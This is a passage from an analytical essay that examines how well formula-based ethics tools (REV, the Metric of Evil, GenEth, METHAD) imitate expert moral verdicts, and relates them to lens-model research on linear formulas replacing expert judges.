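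Their second main finding was that no principle, not even the protection of civilians, completely overshadowed the rest. The comparison with the civilians-only version is weak evidence for this. That version has no relevant input in the three scenarios where civilian non-maleficence isn't at stake, so it answers "neither" in all of them. It would have scored badly there even if every expert put civilians first and considered other principles only when civilians were safe. The published weights describe something close to that attitude. The weights of the other three principles add up to 0.90, so an action that fully violates all three still counts as less bad than one that only harms civilians.

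The experts' own answers are better evidence. If "neither" was about as common in the scenarios without civilians as in the others, the civilians-only score implies that about 44 percent of expert answers in the three civilian scenarios favored avoiding the violation of civilian non-maleficence, and about 38 percent favored the other action. Many experts were therefore willing to accept what the team classified as a violation. The fitted model doesn't show this split because its output can match only one group.

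### No cases held out

The team used all the scenarios and all the experts to choose the weights, then reported how well those weights scored on the same answers. It selected the weights with the best average score across hundreds of random splits, and every expert was in the standard half many times. The splits were therefore not held-out testing of the kind described earlier, because they never separated the people used for fitting from the people used for testing.

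Picking the best ranking afterwards would appear to succeed even if the experts shared no priorities. Suppose they answered "neither" 17.8 percent of the time and tossed a coin for the rest. Small majorities would form by chance in each scenario, and the best of the 24 rankings would match about 54 percent of the answers that favored an action. REV matched 57 percent, so the experts probably did lean the same way on some of the dilemmas, but not by much.

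The same survey allowed a better test. The team could have calibrated the model on 43 experts and tested it on the other 43. It could also have held out a scenario. If experts rank civilians above necessity and necessity above proportionality, the model can predict the dilemma between civilians and proportionality without being calibrated on it. Three of the six scenarios can be predicted this way. The other three compare principles that are adjacent in the ranking, such as necessity and proportionality, whose order can't be inferred from the remaining scenarios.

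Even success on those three would leave a large gap. The formula allows for degrees of violation, but the calibration treated an action as either violating a principle or not. The results therefore don't show how to compare seven civilian casualties with a grossly disproportionate attack on an army, or 70,000 with a mildly disproportionate one. Giving "proportionality" a weight without a scale has the fault that the Government Analysis Function warned about, which is that people judge the criterion by its name alone.

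### Significance from repetition

Reed and colleagues used statistical tests to support a ranking in which REV beats the experts, experts beat non-experts, and non-experts beat random choice. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were equal. The researchers treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

The article gives the sample size for each group as 1,000, the number of random splits, but its p-values fit an even larger number. The reported p-values of 0.17 for the Metric against the military experts and 0.14 for non-experts against humanities experts come out only if every rater is counted again in every split, so that 55 non-experts become 55,000 observations. Splitting the same people again adds no new opinions, yet with four times as many splits and the same averages, the 0.17 would fall to about 0.03 and become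 significant.

Ecologists have had the same problem with computer simulations. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues discuss a model of a rocky reef that researchers ran 8,000 times with each of three assumptions about how lobsters feed. The differences were highly significant, yet the researchers concluded from looking at the output that the assumption hardly mattered. White and colleagues recommend judging the size of a difference instead. In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) make the same objection and propose that modelers stop adding runs once the variance of the results stabilizes. The Huntsville team could use that rule to find how many splits it needs for a stable average over its 86 experts, but not to find how well the average applies to other experts.

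Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Humanities experts agreed with the panel in 37.0 percent of comparisons and random raters in 36.4 percent, and the article reports this gap as significant at the 0.001 level. But with 35 people in the group, chance alone would typically move its average by about 1.3 percentage points, twice the gap. Military experts' lead over non-experts could also easily be due to chance. REV's lead over the experts is much larger, more than nine points, but the model had been fitted to their answers.

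Splitting the experts properly would have helped, but it would not have solved every problem. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) shows that results from overlapping splits depend on one another, because an observation used for fitting in one split is used for testing in another. Ordinary confidence intervals can then be too narrow, particularly when researchers compare two models, as the Huntsville team did with REV and the Metric.

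### The older model finds different factors

The team also recalibrated the Metric of Evil to the new survey, using the casualty figures and other consequences in the six scenarios. The weight on civilian casualties fell to 51 percent, and the weight on utilities destroyed on the friendly side rose to about 40 percent. Everything else shared the remainder, including intention, which mattered much less than before.

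The better-fitting version for the historical wars gave facilities no weight. The weight they receive here probably reflects a coincidence in a scenario or two, as seems to have happened with enemy prisoners in the historical wars. The participants were different people, which may account for some of the change, but it is hard to believe that experts had come to care about friendly power stations and waterworks almost as much as about civilian casualties. A factor that appears or vanishes when the cases change is unlikely to be what shapes expert judgment.

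The recalibrated Metric scored 37.8 percent, also worse than a coin toss, even on the cases used to fit it. This is surprising, because it had so many adjustable numbers and only six verdicts to get right. The Metric may have returned ties in some scenarios, or the search may have missed better weights.

Reed and colleagues take REV's lead over the Metric as a sign that principles describe expert judgment better than consequences do, but the comparison favored REV. The team built each scenario around two of REV's four principles and specified in REV's input which action violated which principle, while the Metric's input contained only the counts. A fairer test would use cases that neither model's designers had written and have people who didn't know the experts' verdicts assign the principles.

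### The defence, and a doubt about fixed weights

Reed and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the dilemmas. They designed the scenarios to force a choice between two bad options, and they argue that this pressure brought out people's priorities. They add that it is hard for any model to score well when experts disagree so much. They do not claim that REV represents how people think, though many participants commented that they had weighed principles against each other.

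The point about difficulty is fair, since easy cases would have raised everyone's agreement rate without distinguishing one principle from another. But this kind of disagreement also occurs outside invented dilemmas with two options. *Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply the legal rule of proportionality, which limits the civilian harm an army may cause when it attacks a military target. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the study surveyed 289 academic experts on law and moral philosophy, from 11 countries, and 234 military officers. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the results, reports that experts could not reach reasonable convergence on how many civilians an attack may kill as a side effect, a question military lawyers face in ordinary operations. If experts differ that much over the meaning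 of one principle, a tool that takes "violates proportionality" as an input will give different verdicts depending on who fills it in.

Reed and colleagues themselves question the fixed weights that REV shares with the Metric. They suspect that self-defense, for example, may matter more than justice in one situation and less in another, and they call this possibly one of the most important philosophical issues the model raises. Separate weights for different kinds of scenario might improve the fit, but someone would have to define the kinds. The existing data could not help with that, because they include only one scenario per pair of principles. A model with its own weights for each scenario could match the majority every time, so a perfect match would not be evidence for the model.

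Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to obtain weights without asking anyone. They have in mind a program that simulates more military scenarios than a human could judge, and they calculate the weights from how much each ethical measure varies across the simulations. They reason that a measure with much the same variance under every course of action does little to tell the options apart. But one of their formulas gives such a measure more weight, because it sets the weight by entropy, which is greatest when the variances are equal. With two options, a measure whose variance is split evenly between them gets about twice the weight of one whose variance is split 90 to 10.

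Even if the formula were corrected, its weights would still measure how useful a number is for distinguishing options, which Akay and colleagues accept is different from how much people think a harm matters. They rely on the commander to build moral importance into the scales beforehand and to choose among the final options. They describe the weighting problem in automated testing as still largely unsolved.

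## Tools trained on cases with agreed answers

The experts in the REV survey disagreed so much that no model could have matched them often. Designers can avoid that problem by training a tool only on cases where ethicists agree on the answer. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked this way since the 2000s. They think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They also expect agreement in many areas where autonomous machines are likely to work, because people agree more easily on how machines ought to treat them than on how they ought to treat one another.

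*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) described an adviser for health workers, based on Beauchamp and Childress's principles. The adviser covered one kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help, and staff can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014; journal version 2018) described the adviser's successor, which handles any dilemma between two actions.

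### From cases to a rule

In GenEth, an ethicist first lists the ethically relevant features of each action and gives each feature an integer. The integer is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent, and its magnitude is the degree of presence or absence. Each feature comes with a duty to maximize it (respect for autonomy, for instance) or to minimize it (harm). GenEth flips the sign for duties to minimize, so that a positive number always means the action satisfies the duty.

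GenEth represents each action as a row of integers, one for each duty. It subtracts the worse action's row from the better one's to make a positive case, which records how much more or less the better action satisfies each duty. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and gives a negative case. GenEth then searches for a rule that covers every positive case and no negative one.

The Andersons' main example is a car that can take over from its driver. Their first two cases involve three duties:

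| Case | Action | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| | Take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| | Difference | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| | Leave driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
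| | Difference | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A rule has one or more clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty. An action counts as preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. Since the values run from −1 to 1, the differences run from −2 to 2. GenEth therefore begins with the clause (−2, −2, −2), which any case would meet.

That clause also covers the negative of case 1, (0, 0, −2), so GenEth raises the minimums until the clause excludes it. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough, and the clause still covers the positive case, (0, 0, 2). After one case, the rule is "autonomy at least −1".

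Case 2 breaks this rule twice. Its positive version, (0, 2, −2), fails the minimum for autonomy, and its negative version, (0, −2, 2), passes. Raising the minimum for lane-keeping to −1 shuts out the negative version, but the positive one still needs a clause of its own. That clause also starts at (−2, −2, −2). Its minimum for lane-keeping has to rise to 1, because at 0 it would let the negative of case 1 back in. The rule is now:

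(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

An action is preferable if it is better for lane-keeping, or if it is at most slightly worse for both lane-keeping and autonomy.

This method almost guarantees a perfect score on the training cases. GenEth can give each positive case its own clause, with minimums equal to that case's differences, unless some negative case does at least as well as the positive one on every duty.

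Four more cases introduce the speed limit and imminent harm to people: a driver speeding to a hospital, a driver braking for a bale of hay with another car close behind, a driver speeding wildly for no apparent reason, and a driver about to hit a pedestrian. The rule for all six cases has five clauses. In Anderson and Anderson's paraphrase, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

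The actual rule is cruder than the paraphrase. One clause requires only that an action be better for lane-keeping, and another only that it be better at preventing harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian, the automated control would steer back, and taking control is better by 2 for lane-keeping but worse by 4 for preventing harm. Taking control is then preferable under the first clause, and leaving the driver in control is preferable under the second. GenEth treats two actions that are each preferable to the other as equally good, so it would rank hitting the pedestrian level with missing her. If an ethicist entered this case, GenEth would have to correct the rule. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the result.

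They chose rules with clauses because, they report, they had earlier proved that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact. But fixed weights are enough for all six driving cases. With a weight of 2 for lane-keeping and for preventing harm, and 1 for each of the other three duties, the better action scores higher in every case. The same weights also give the sensible answer about the pedestrian, since 2 × 2 − 2 × 4 + 1 × (−2) = −6 counts against taking control. The clauses and the weights give the same verdicts on every training case but different verdicts on the pedestrian case, so the training cases are not enough to determine how the factors combine.

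The agreed cases also do not settle which factors matter. The rule GenEth learned from six cases includes a clause on preventing collisions, which it added because of the case with the bale of hay. In that case, taking control was better by 1 for preventing collisions and by 4 for preventing harm. The clause on harm covers the case on its own, so GenEth could delete the clause on collisions and still fit all six cases.

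### Contradictions that expose a missing factor

GenEth is more useful for identification when it fails to find a rule. If two cases have the same coding but opposite verdicts, no rule can fit both. An ethicist who stands by both verdicts has to say what differs between the cases. Either a feature is missing from the list, or the scale for a listed feature is too coarse.

Suppose the ethicist has listed only autonomy and the speed limit. In the first case, a driver is speeding to a hospital, and the ethicist thinks the car should leave the driver in control. Leaving the driver in control is better by 2 for autonomy and worse by 2 for the speed limit, so the positive case is (2, −2). In the second case, the driver is speeding for fun, and the ethicist thinks the car should take over. The positive case is now (−2, 2), and its negative is (2, −2), the same as the positive case for the hospital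 driver, so the rule would have to both accept and reject (2, −2).

The ethicist will probably answer that the first driver's passenger may die. This adds imminent harm to the list of features. Or the ethicist may answer that the second driver is going much faster, which calls for a wider scale for speed. The Andersons' driving cases use both distinctions. Preventing harm counts in favor of letting the hospital driver speed, and the wild driver's speeding gets a −2 where the hospital driver's gets a −1.

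This procedure has an advantage over the calibration of the military models, where nobody had to explain why two verdicts conflicted. GenEth turns such a conflict into a question about two particular cases, which is much easier to answer than a general question about what influences a person's judgment.

But the answer is only the ethicist's explanation. People can have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them, as Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) point out in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*. An ethicist who was swayed by the hospital driver's politeness might sincerely cite the passenger's health. Checking this would take an experiment that varies only the passenger's health. An ethicist can also resolve any contradiction by naming a feature found only in one case. GenEth cannot reject such a feature at the time, although it will be useless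 for later cases.

GenEth's procedure is also biased towards factors that ethicists are prepared to defend. If an ethicist notices that two verdicts differ only because one driver is a foreigner, the natural response is to change a verdict rather than add nationality to the list. Reed and Jones's condition concerns the factors that influence experts, which may be different.

### The Ethical Turing Test

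To test GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson asked ethicists what should be done in 28 dilemmas and compared their answers with the system's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine can think. The dilemmas involved reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent.

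Only five ethicists took part, and one was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. Individually, they disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven dilemmas.

Seventeen of the 28 dilemmas, including all six of the driving cases above, were training cases on which the system had to match its own ethicist's answers. The other 11 were new. Even if every disagreement fell on the new dilemmas, the four outside ethicists would have agreed with the system in 27 of 44 answers about them, or 61 percent. The true figure is probably higher, but the pooled figure of 88 percent overstates the system's performance on new dilemmas.

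Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the ethicists sided with the system in each of the 28 dilemmas, and take this as a sign of consensus. They report complete agreement on 17 dilemmas and 17 dissenting answers across the other 11. Since no dilemma had more than two dissenters, six must have had two and five must have had one. The six with two dissenters would have been ties without the project's own ethicist. The consensus was still much stronger than on REV's deliberately difficult dilemmas.

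The most disagreement was over whether to try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are also least likely to use such a system for this decision, because it is so sensitive. They expect that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would raise agreement. It might, but a question that already points to the features the rule uses does not test whether an ethicist would have picked them out.

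### A medical adviser with 20 inputs

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) at the Technical University of Munich tried to cover a much wider range of medical dilemmas. Their program, METHAD (short for Medical Ethics Advisor), recommends whether a medical intervention should go ahead. They drew up 20 inputs based on what clinical ethics committees, which advise hospitals on difficult cases, usually discuss.

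Some inputs describe the patient's current health and prospects. Others describe how much the intervention might lengthen or shorten the patient's life or improve or worsen its quality, and how likely each effect is. Patients can use a slider to show whether a longer life or a better one matters more to them, and can state how much risk they would accept. The remaining questions concern autonomy: whether the patient is of age and able to decide, how well any written instructions fit the present situation, and how well a relative or other representative knows the patient's wishes.

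METHAD combines the answers in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts joined by weighted arrows. A positive arrow means that more of one concept leads to more of another, and a negative arrow means that it leads to less. The weighted inputs to each concept are added up, and an S-shaped curve converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the arrow from decision-making capacity to autonomy has a weight of 0.9, and the arrow from adulthood to autonomy has a weight of 0.6. A fully capable adult scores 1 on both, so the sum is 1.5, which a common version of the curve converts to 0.82. For an adult with no capacity, the sum is 0.6 and the result is 0.65. The value for autonomy then becomes an input to the concepts its arrows point to, and the process repeats until the numbers settle. The final output runs from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favor).

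In one of the team's examples, a 10-year-old with leukemia is suffering badly from chemotherapy and the parents want to stop it. The treatment is highly effective and the prognosis is good. METHAD recommends continuing, as human ethicists do.

METHAD's map has 21 concepts and 54 arrows. The team set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random sets, keeps those that come closest to the desired answers, recombines them and occasionally changes them at random. The team preferred this design to a large neural network because it can learn from few cases and ethicists can inspect the weights.

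For training, the team collected 69 cases from medical ethics casebooks. It had considered court rulings and public surveys but rejected both, because judges take account of things that are irrelevant to ethics and surveys cannot convey the detail of a real case. Many of the books recommended a solution. Where they did not, ethicists at the team's institute specified what a committee would most likely decide. A project description by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, which funded the work, says that the cases were to be ones with "a common understanding about the permissible resolutions".

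METHAD was trained on a mixture of textbook authors' solutions and the team's predictions of committees' verdicts. No panel judged the cases independently, so there is no figure for how often two ethicists would agree on them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of METHAD's error a better tool could avoid.

### What 69 cases can establish

The team calibrated METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, and did this three times with different splits. For each split, they trained ten versions and averaged the results. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval.

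| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
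| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The 75 percent figure is more informative than any figure for the military models because it comes from held-out cases, but it is imprecise. If the 69 cases were a random sample of the dilemmas that committees face, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 64 to 84 percent, and about 57 to 95 percent for the 14 cases on withholding or withdrawing treatment. The real uncertainty is larger because casebook authors do not choose their cases at random.

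Meier and colleagues also give no simple baseline. If two thirds of the 69 answers favored intervention, a program that approved every intervention would score 67 percent, which is inside METHAD's interval. Sorting the outputs into approval and rejection also loses information. They note that an output of 0.45 counts as wrong when the ethicists' answer is 0.6, but 0.55 counts as right when the ethicists' answer is 1.

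Another doubt is that some of the training data reflects the team's own beliefs about which factors matter. With only about 46 cases to train on at a time and 54 arrows to weight, the team enlarged the data by copying cases and changing one input in each copy. A similar experiment could reveal what sways ethicists, but the team used these copies to teach METHAD which factors are supposed to make a difference.

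If the test included near-identical copies of cases METHAD was trained on, its success would partly be memorization. The usual precaution is to keep each original and all its copies on the same side of the split. Meier and colleagues say they balanced the splits by type of case but mention no rule for copies, so some could have ended up on both sides. Widespread overlap is unlikely, because it would have made the gap between training and test results smaller than 17 points. The risk is highest for refusal of treatment, where the team added extra copies to fix a failure.

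### The patients who said no

Early versions of METHAD gave wrong answers when a competent patient refused a very beneficial treatment. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Most ethicists agree that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal even if the patient will die, but METHAD's output in favor of treating such patients against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high.

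Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that this happened because benefit and autonomy favored the same decision in the vast majority of training cases. Most patients want treatments that bring great benefits at little risk. The two conflicted in too few cases for METHAD to learn that autonomy should take priority.

The team had given METHAD the right factors, with inputs for the patient's capacity and wishes and for the benefits of treatment. It still gave the wrong answer because the cases did not show how those factors combine. This is the clearest evidence so far against a simple version of the sufficiency reading, on which a designer needs only a list of factors. A rule with clauses could have made a competent adult's refusal decisive, whereas a network of weights has to approximate that rule by making autonomy outweigh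 even a very large benefit.

To fix this failure, the team added more altered cases in which autonomy was decisive. Refusals then became METHAD's best category, with 92 percent agreement in testing. The repair may have worked, but copies of the same cases in both the training and test sets could also explain the result. The team also made the repair after seeing where METHAD failed, so those cases were no longer a fully independent test.

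The repair also depended on the team already knowing the answer. Medical ethicists have discussed Jehovah's Witnesses for decades, so the team recognized the error at once and knew which cases to add. If METHAD had missed an interaction between factors that nobody had noticed, the team would have seen a few wrong answers with no obvious way to fix them.

### Justice, and the commentaries

METHAD leaves out the fourth of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, justice, which requires a fair distribution of medical resources. Meier and colleagues found no agreed theory of fair distribution to put into the program. Britain's health service tries to get the most benefit from its budget, whereas the American system traditionally relies more on individual responsibility. METHAD therefore covers only the individual patient and leaves questions such as cost to its users. The team also thinks distributive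 justice has little bearing on most individual cases.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, reject this, arguing that social and economic circumstances are inseparable from the other considerations behind an ethical judgment, and that a proposal which omits justice is itself unethical. A narrower question is whether the omission makes METHAD worse at matching ethicists, which its designers could test by adding the relevant inputs. METHAD did poorly on requests for futile treatment, where cost might well influence a committee. This is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't show that the omission was the cause, since the result rests on nine cases and has other possible explanations.

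More than two dozen groups of authors have commented on the project, according to the team's web page, *METHAD*. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, suspect a bias towards intervention. One reason they give is that METHAD counts an output of 0.5 as approval, which leaves no neutral midpoint. This can't matter much, because an output of exactly 0.5 will be rare, though treating a band of outputs around it as "uncertain" would be an improvement. Their more serious reason is that two of METHAD's three principles, doing good and avoiding harm, concern outcomes, and only autonomy can oppose them. The early failure with refusals was a bias of this kind, but Meier's explanation, a shortage of suitable cases, accounts for it without any fault in the choice of principles.

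Demaree-Cotton and colleagues ask whether METHAD could do better than the committees it imitates. A program that detects lung cancer can outperform radiologists because its training data include cancers they missed but later tests confirmed. Ethics has no such test, so a program trained only on committees' verdicts can at best match the committees. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues allow that combining verdicts from many committees might even out individual mistakes and give better advice than any single committee.

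They also consider the training cases rather obvious. It is fairly clear that doctors should perform painful emergency surgery on an unconscious adult if it is necessary to save the patient's life and likely to work. It is much less clear whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life, as in the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby whose treatment was the subject of a long dispute. A trade-off that is acceptable in the first case may not be acceptable in the second. This seriously limits any tool that learns from agreed answers. Such answers make the training data cleaner, but people most want help with cases that lack them.

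Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), in *AIgorithmic Ethics*, object that the team never explained why ethical decisions need an AI tool. Meier and colleagues answered some of their critics later that year in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?*, where they separated criticisms of METHAD's development from the general question of whether hospitals should use such systems. They had started that debate themselves and had suggested using METHAD for teaching and informal guidance, not to replace committees.

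No improved version of METHAD seems to have followed. In 2026 Meier still gave its accuracy as 75 percent, called this a good result for a pilot study, and wrote that clinical use would require much higher agreement. His article compares METHAD with chatbots and concludes that real decisions are best left to humans for now.

### Who codes the inputs

The computer scientist Bruce McLaren, whose view of such tools Reed and Jones cite, built two programs that give no verdicts. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and points out relevant similarities and differences. SIROCCO takes a dilemma in engineering ethics and retrieves past cases and professional principles that may bear on it. McLaren thinks designers must either keep a rich description of a case and leave the verdict to a person, or simplify the description enough for a program to calculate a verdict.

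GenEth illustrates a drawback of simplifying. One of the new questions in the Ethical Turing Test concerned a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit. An ethicist might code this like the hospital driver's speeding, with −1 for leaving the driver in control and 1 for taking over. The six-case rule then has the car take control. Another ethicist might think such a small excess violates no duty worth recording and enter 0 for both actions. The rule then leaves the driver alone. Both ethicists have applied the rule correctly to the same facts, but their verdicts differ because of a moral judgment each made before the program ran.

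REV had the same weakness. METHAD's inputs are closer to what Reed and Jones had in mind. Two nurses will almost always agree on whether a patient is of age. A patient's preference for a longer or a better life is subjective in one sense, but two nurses who ask the same patient can record the same answer. They are less likely to agree on whether someone is "marginally" or "moderately" capable of deciding, or on how well a daughter knows her father's wishes. Forecasts of life expectancy and quality of life also leave room for judgment. Coin and Dubljević conclude that METHAD's recommendations would vary with the person using it.

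METHAD's test could not detect this, because the same team coded the inputs and entered the answers. In many cases the coders could have seen the book's solution while they chose the numbers. A coder who knows that the solution is to respect a patient's refusal may be more likely to classify the patient as fully capable. Using coders who had not seen the solutions would have removed that risk.

The trade-off is real, but McLaren's programs do not avoid simplification entirely. SIROCCO gives no verdict, yet its users still have to translate each case into a restricted formal language before the program can compare it with others. Designers also cannot tell from the need to simplify how much accuracy they will lose. GenEth can add a feature whenever a contradiction shows that its description is not detailed enough, though this means more coding for its users. Some of METHAD's errors in testing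 may come from details that its 20 inputs leave out, but others probably come from having so few cases to learn from.

Designers could start to separate these causes by asking several clinicians to code the same cases independently. If METHAD's recommendations changed depending on who coded the case, better weights would not solve the problem. If the recommendations stayed the same and were still wrong, the cause would be the choice of inputs, the weights or the form of the map. Neither the Andersons nor the Munich team reports such a comparison.

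## What research on simple formulas shows about imitating experts

Reed and Jones had reason to think that a simple formula could do an expert's work, because Robyn Dawes had found that weighted sums, even with randomly chosen weights, often predict better than trained people do. Reed and Jones repeat his condition that somebody must choose suitable inputs and his explanation that people are bad at combining different kinds of information.

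Dawes studied predictions, such as which applicants will do well in graduate school. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. According to Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study. Researchers had fitted those formulas to known outcomes, but a formula that imitates an expert gets its weights from the expert's judgments, so its designer doesn't need outcome data.

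### A formula in place of an expert

In judgment analysis, an expert rates many cases, each described by the same measurable inputs. A regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the inputs as close as possible to the expert's ratings, and this formula rates new cases in the expert's place. Henry Wallace, later the American vice-president, suggested a similar method in 1923 for finding out how corn judges reach their ratings.

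Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked when such a formula will be more accurate than the expert it imitates. He measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 1 when judgments rise and fall exactly in step with outcomes and 0 when knowing one is no help in predicting the other. His starting point was the lens model equation:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
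- Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the inputs predicts the outcomes.
- Rₛ is how well the best weighted sum of the inputs predicts the expert's judgments. Researchers usually call it consistency.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high when the expert weights the inputs much as the world does.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert tends to depart from the formula in the right direction.

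Replacing the expert with the formula sets Rₛ to 1, which removes the second half of the equation and leaves an accuracy of G × Rₑ. The formula gains from being perfectly consistent but loses whatever the expert knew that a weighted sum cannot express.

Goldberg's data came from 29 clinical psychologists who rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The outcome was the patient's actual diagnosis. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first half of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to 0.05, for a total of 0.29. (Goldberg reported an average of 0.28. The difference is due to rounding and averaging.) The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. It gains 0.07 from consistency but loses nearly 0.05 by leaving out the psychologist's other knowledge, so it is only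 slightly more accurate than the psychologist.

Goldberg found that 86 percent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When he fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the figure was still 72 percent. The result is more impressive because clinicians commonly believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern, not added up.

Goldberg found no such improvement for the group. The average of all 29 ratings of each patient had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula, while a formula fitted to those averages scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the individual fluctuation. The military tools imitate panels, and this result suggests that a formula fitted to a panel's judgments would make them easier to obtain but no more accurate.

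### Weights that hardly matter

In 1971 Dawes said that these formulas succeed because they extract an expert's valid principles and leave out the effects of headaches and boredom. To check this, he had an assistant build formulas with random weights. The assistant put the inputs on a common scale, made each count in the right direction, and drew 10,000 sets of weights for each prediction task. On average these formulas did about as well as the ones fitted to experts, and Dawes wrote that his explanation had been wrong.

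Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the figures, which are correlations with the outcome. The last column is for weights fitted to known outcomes and tested on held-out cases.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
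| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, 80 judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, 41 judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The judges' weights added little or nothing to the formulas' accuracy. The judges contributed by choosing the inputs and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

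The 0.19 for faculty ratings is one of the less solid figures in the table, because Dawes could use the admissions committee's scores for only 23 of the 111 students. But the general pattern has held up. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers that covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, while the formulas that imitated them averaged 0.64.

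Most of those judges were novices, often learning an artificial task in a laboratory. In the 27 tasks with expert judges, the formulas' advantage was only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices. C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts were right more often than novices when they departed from their own formulas. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) looked at 35 studies, excluding those in which judges received feedback, and found no clear evidence that expertise made a difference. The small advantage over experts may therefore partly reflect the tasks they were given. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes the improvement in earlier reviews as slight, though its own corrections for measurement error and similar problems made the improvement larger.

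### No outcome to check against

All of these comparisons need an outcome that does not depend on the judge's opinion. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that lacked one, because four of the five quantities in the lens model equation cannot be calculated without it. For moral verdicts, only Rₛ can be calculated, and it measures how well the formula matches the expert, not whether either is right.

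If a designer treats the expert's own verdicts as the outcome, the expert's accuracy is 1 by definition. The formula's accuracy is Rₛ, which cannot exceed 1, so the formula can at best tie with the expert. It can still be more accurate than a panel's average member by matching the majority's verdicts, but it would be so even if the majority were mistaken.

In one study, 43 bank officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than the formulas fitted to their answers. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, 72 percent of the formulas were more accurate than the officers whose answers they were fitted to. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified about 80 percent of the firms, more than the average officer did. These comparisons required a record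 of which firms went bankrupt.

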